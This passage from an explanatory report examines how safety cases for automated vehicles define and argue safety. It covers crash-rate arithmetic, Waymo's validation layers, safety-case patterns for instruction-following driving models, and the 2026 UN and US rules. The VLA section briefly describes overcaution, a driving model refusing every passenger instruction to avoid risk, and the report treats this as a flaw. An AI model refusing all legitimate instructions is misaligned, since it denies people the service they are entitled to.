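| Careful human driver | The car does less harm than a careful person would | The benchmark represents careful driving on the same roads | Many miles on the road, or a validated driver model | Too few miles with the current software |

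The definitions also differ in how much evidence remains valid after an update. If engineers retrain the policy but leave the filter, sensors and brakes alone, the proof and the brake tests still apply. They would have to measure cut-ins again, because other drivers may cut in more often if the new policy leaves larger gaps. Results for a cost limit describe one trained policy, so engineers have to repeat those tests after retraining. They also have to start a new crash record, unless they can show that the new version drives enough like the old one. A company that retrains often therefore has a strong practical reason to base as much of the argument as possible on components that don't change.

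A single assurance case can use several definitions of safety, because one can supply what another lacks. As an invented example, suppose careful drivers have 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, and a developer claims that its car has fewer. A proof rules out collisions with the vehicle ahead as long as its assumptions hold. That leaves the risk from failed assumptions and from crashes that the proof does not cover.

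| Source of risk | Events per million miles | Share that injure someone | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cut-in | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Road user not detected | 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| Weaker braking than assumed in an emergency | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |
| Another vehicle hits the car | 12 | 1 in 20 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.7 |

The first three rows add up to 1.1, which would meet the target. Crashes caused by others, in the fourth row, raise the total to 1.7, so the claim fails. An RSS case could leave out most of these crashes because the car would not be responsible for them, but a comparison with human drivers has to include them.

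The numbers in the third column are the hardest to obtain, and the result depends heavily on them. If 1 in 5,000 unsafe cut-ins injured someone, cut-ins alone would cause two injury crashes per million miles.

### Waymo's argument from architecture

Waymo says it trains and checks its learned driver using a simulator, an AI critic and an independent validation layer in the car. An assurance case must make a claim about each component and support it with evidence. Simulator results support claims about driving on the road only if the simulated traffic and sensor data are realistic enough. The critic helps only if it finds bad driving that the developers' other measures miss, which one can test by giving it known examples. The important measure of the validation layer is the share of dangerous trajectories it stops.

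The case also has to show that the components do not fail together. Suppose the learned driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 trips, and the validation layer misses one such trajectory in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 10 million trips. But if a tenth of the dangerous proposals involve an object that neither component can detect, one gets through about once in 100,000 trips, a hundred times as often. Sharing sensors, training data or an underlying model could create such blind spots, so any claim that a layer is independent needs evidence.

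An architecture also protects only against what its components are designed to detect. A layer that checks only for collisions would let a car drive past a stopped school bus if no child was in its path.

Waymo has also published twelve readiness criteria for new software releases. They extend the safety case beyond crash rates, but each criterion needs a measure, a threshold and results before it supports a claim. A good result on one criterion should not offset a poor result on another. For example, a low collision rate should not make up for repeated violations around school buses.

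### Driving models that take instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and text into driving actions. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or turn, which creates a new hazard because the instruction may be dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable argument patterns for these models, including one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Safety engineers fill in the blanks in each pattern for their own system.

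Their method, RAISE, begins with a standard hazard analysis that lists what the system should do, how it could malfunction and how serious the result would be. For SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator, they listed five functions and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. They extended the analysis to include safe instructions and their expected outcomes, because a car could avoid every crash caused by obeying a passenger if it refused all instructions. An algorithm then builds the assurance case by filling in the patterns, dividing each claim into narrower ones and attaching evidence to the narrowest.

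The patterns make it harder to overlook a situation, but developers must choose a definition of safety before "dangerous instruction" has a definite meaning. Suppose a passenger tells the car to keep its speed. In state A, the earlier filter with the braking-distance barrier would allow this, but an RSS layer with a one-second response time and comfortable braking would not. In state B, that filter would refuse too, but a rule that refuses instructions only when time-to-collision is below 2 seconds would allow it, because time-to-collision is 2.5 seconds. The same car could therefore satisfy or violate the claim that it rejects dangerous instructions, depending on the definition of safety, which the pattern does not specify.

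The top claim in the example is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claim's context includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, and other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The case therefore provides little support for a claim about real streets, where people react to the car. Yu and colleagues also justify accepting safe instructions partly as a way to avoid too many penalty points, which is relevant to the benchmark score, but a passenger would need a different justification.

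### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation approved two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries with other systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, they must also show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, equip vehicles to record safety data, and monitor performance after deployment. Both UN Regulation No. 185 and the global regulation require a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and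 GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the case under the former, and a designated assessor may do so under the latter.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the regulation's central principle, which is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The first requirement matters even for a car with an excellent crash record. If the car passes stopped school buses because of a software fault that the manufacturer could easily correct, the risk is hard to call reasonable, however few people the car has injured.

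UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, but the earliest date for Regulation No. 185 is about 30 January 2027. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless "more than one-fifth of the Contracting Parties" object.

The global regulation follows another procedure. A favourable vote formally establishes the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each country in the agreement should then begin adopting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. The vote alone does not change manufacturers' obligations in the United States.

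### No official safe set

The UN rules leave the choice between the five definitions largely to manufacturers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a website that tracks vehicle regulation. According to the same reports, China is basing its national regulation on the global draft but adding more detailed provisions, so national rules may become more specific.

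The comparison with a careful driver comes closest to an official definition, but it does not specify which states are safe or how to calculate risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) summarises draft guidance that treats the careful driver as a general standard of comparison. Under this guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and take account of national differences. They may use a simulated reference driver, required behaviours or both, with no presumption that one approach is better. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the same summary.

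This flexibility makes sense while researchers still disagree about the definitions, but it puts a heavy burden on the reviewer, who has to judge the chosen reference driver as well as the test results.

Individual numbers in the rules are not enough to define a safe set. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an amendment proposed in May 2026 put a deceleration of 4 m/s² into an annex table of the global regulation. Deriving a safe set from that number would also require a response time and an assumption about the vehicle ahead.

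A manufacturer may instead use a risk function for monitoring. The European Commission has tested possible safety performance indicators, measures that a manufacturer would track after deployment, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the results, distance headway separated crashes from normal driving better than time-to-collision did, with an area under the curve of 0.883 compared with 0.832.

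Those scores are useful for comparing indicators, but an indicator with a high score can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a threshold flags 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal driving, which is roughly consistent with a score of 0.88. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 2,500 precedes a crash. The score also depends on when researchers measure the gap, because it is short just before contact in every crash.

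### Learned systems under the rules

The UN's working groups are discussing how to amend the rules, with draft proposals due by January 2029. Japan has proposed looking at end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the concerns include that the model's decisions are hard to understand, its results are hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find.

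An assurance case is harder to divide into parts when the driving model is end-to-end. In a conventional system, developers can argue separately that the detector finds pedestrians and that the planner avoids every detected pedestrian. An end-to-end model may have no separate detector to test. Its developers can still test the driving as a whole or add an external filter, but the filter needs its own way of detecting pedestrians.

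The Netherlands has suggested a management system for AI that would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would suit companies that retrain often, but a company's good process is only weak evidence that a particular release is safe. Waymo's school-bus problem followed a software update, and a management system would have to detect such a change before it reached the whole fleet.

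Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. A manufacturer could therefore have to make a claim without knowing what evidence a reviewer will accept.

### American rules and technical standards

US guidance on safety cases is at an early stage. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, though NHTSA may extend the deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Members of Congress have also proposed legislation that would require a safety case.

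NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 existing American vehicle standards apply to innovative designs, particularly vehicles with automated driving systems. A car can meet standards for its brakes and lights and still have a dangerous driving policy, so compliance would support only one branch of its assurance case.

In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked to extend its crash-reporting programme for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. If companies no longer had to report some minor crashes in detail, independent researchers would find it harder to compare automated cars with human drivers.

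UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, lists topics that an assurance case has to address, including hazards, machine learning and maintenance. It doesn't prescribe a design or a maximum crash rate. It is mainly useful for exposing omissions, because developers have to explain why a listed hazard doesn't apply before they can leave it out.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A self-play policy that drives well among copies of itself but hits cars that drive more cautiously poses this kind of hazard. Every component works as designed, and the developers discover the hazard only by testing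 the policy in traffic that it did not train with.

Neither standard supplies a safe set or a risk function. A developer could use RSS distances, a reference driver or a limit on collision risk in an assurance case that follows both standards, but would have to justify the choice separately for each operational design domain.
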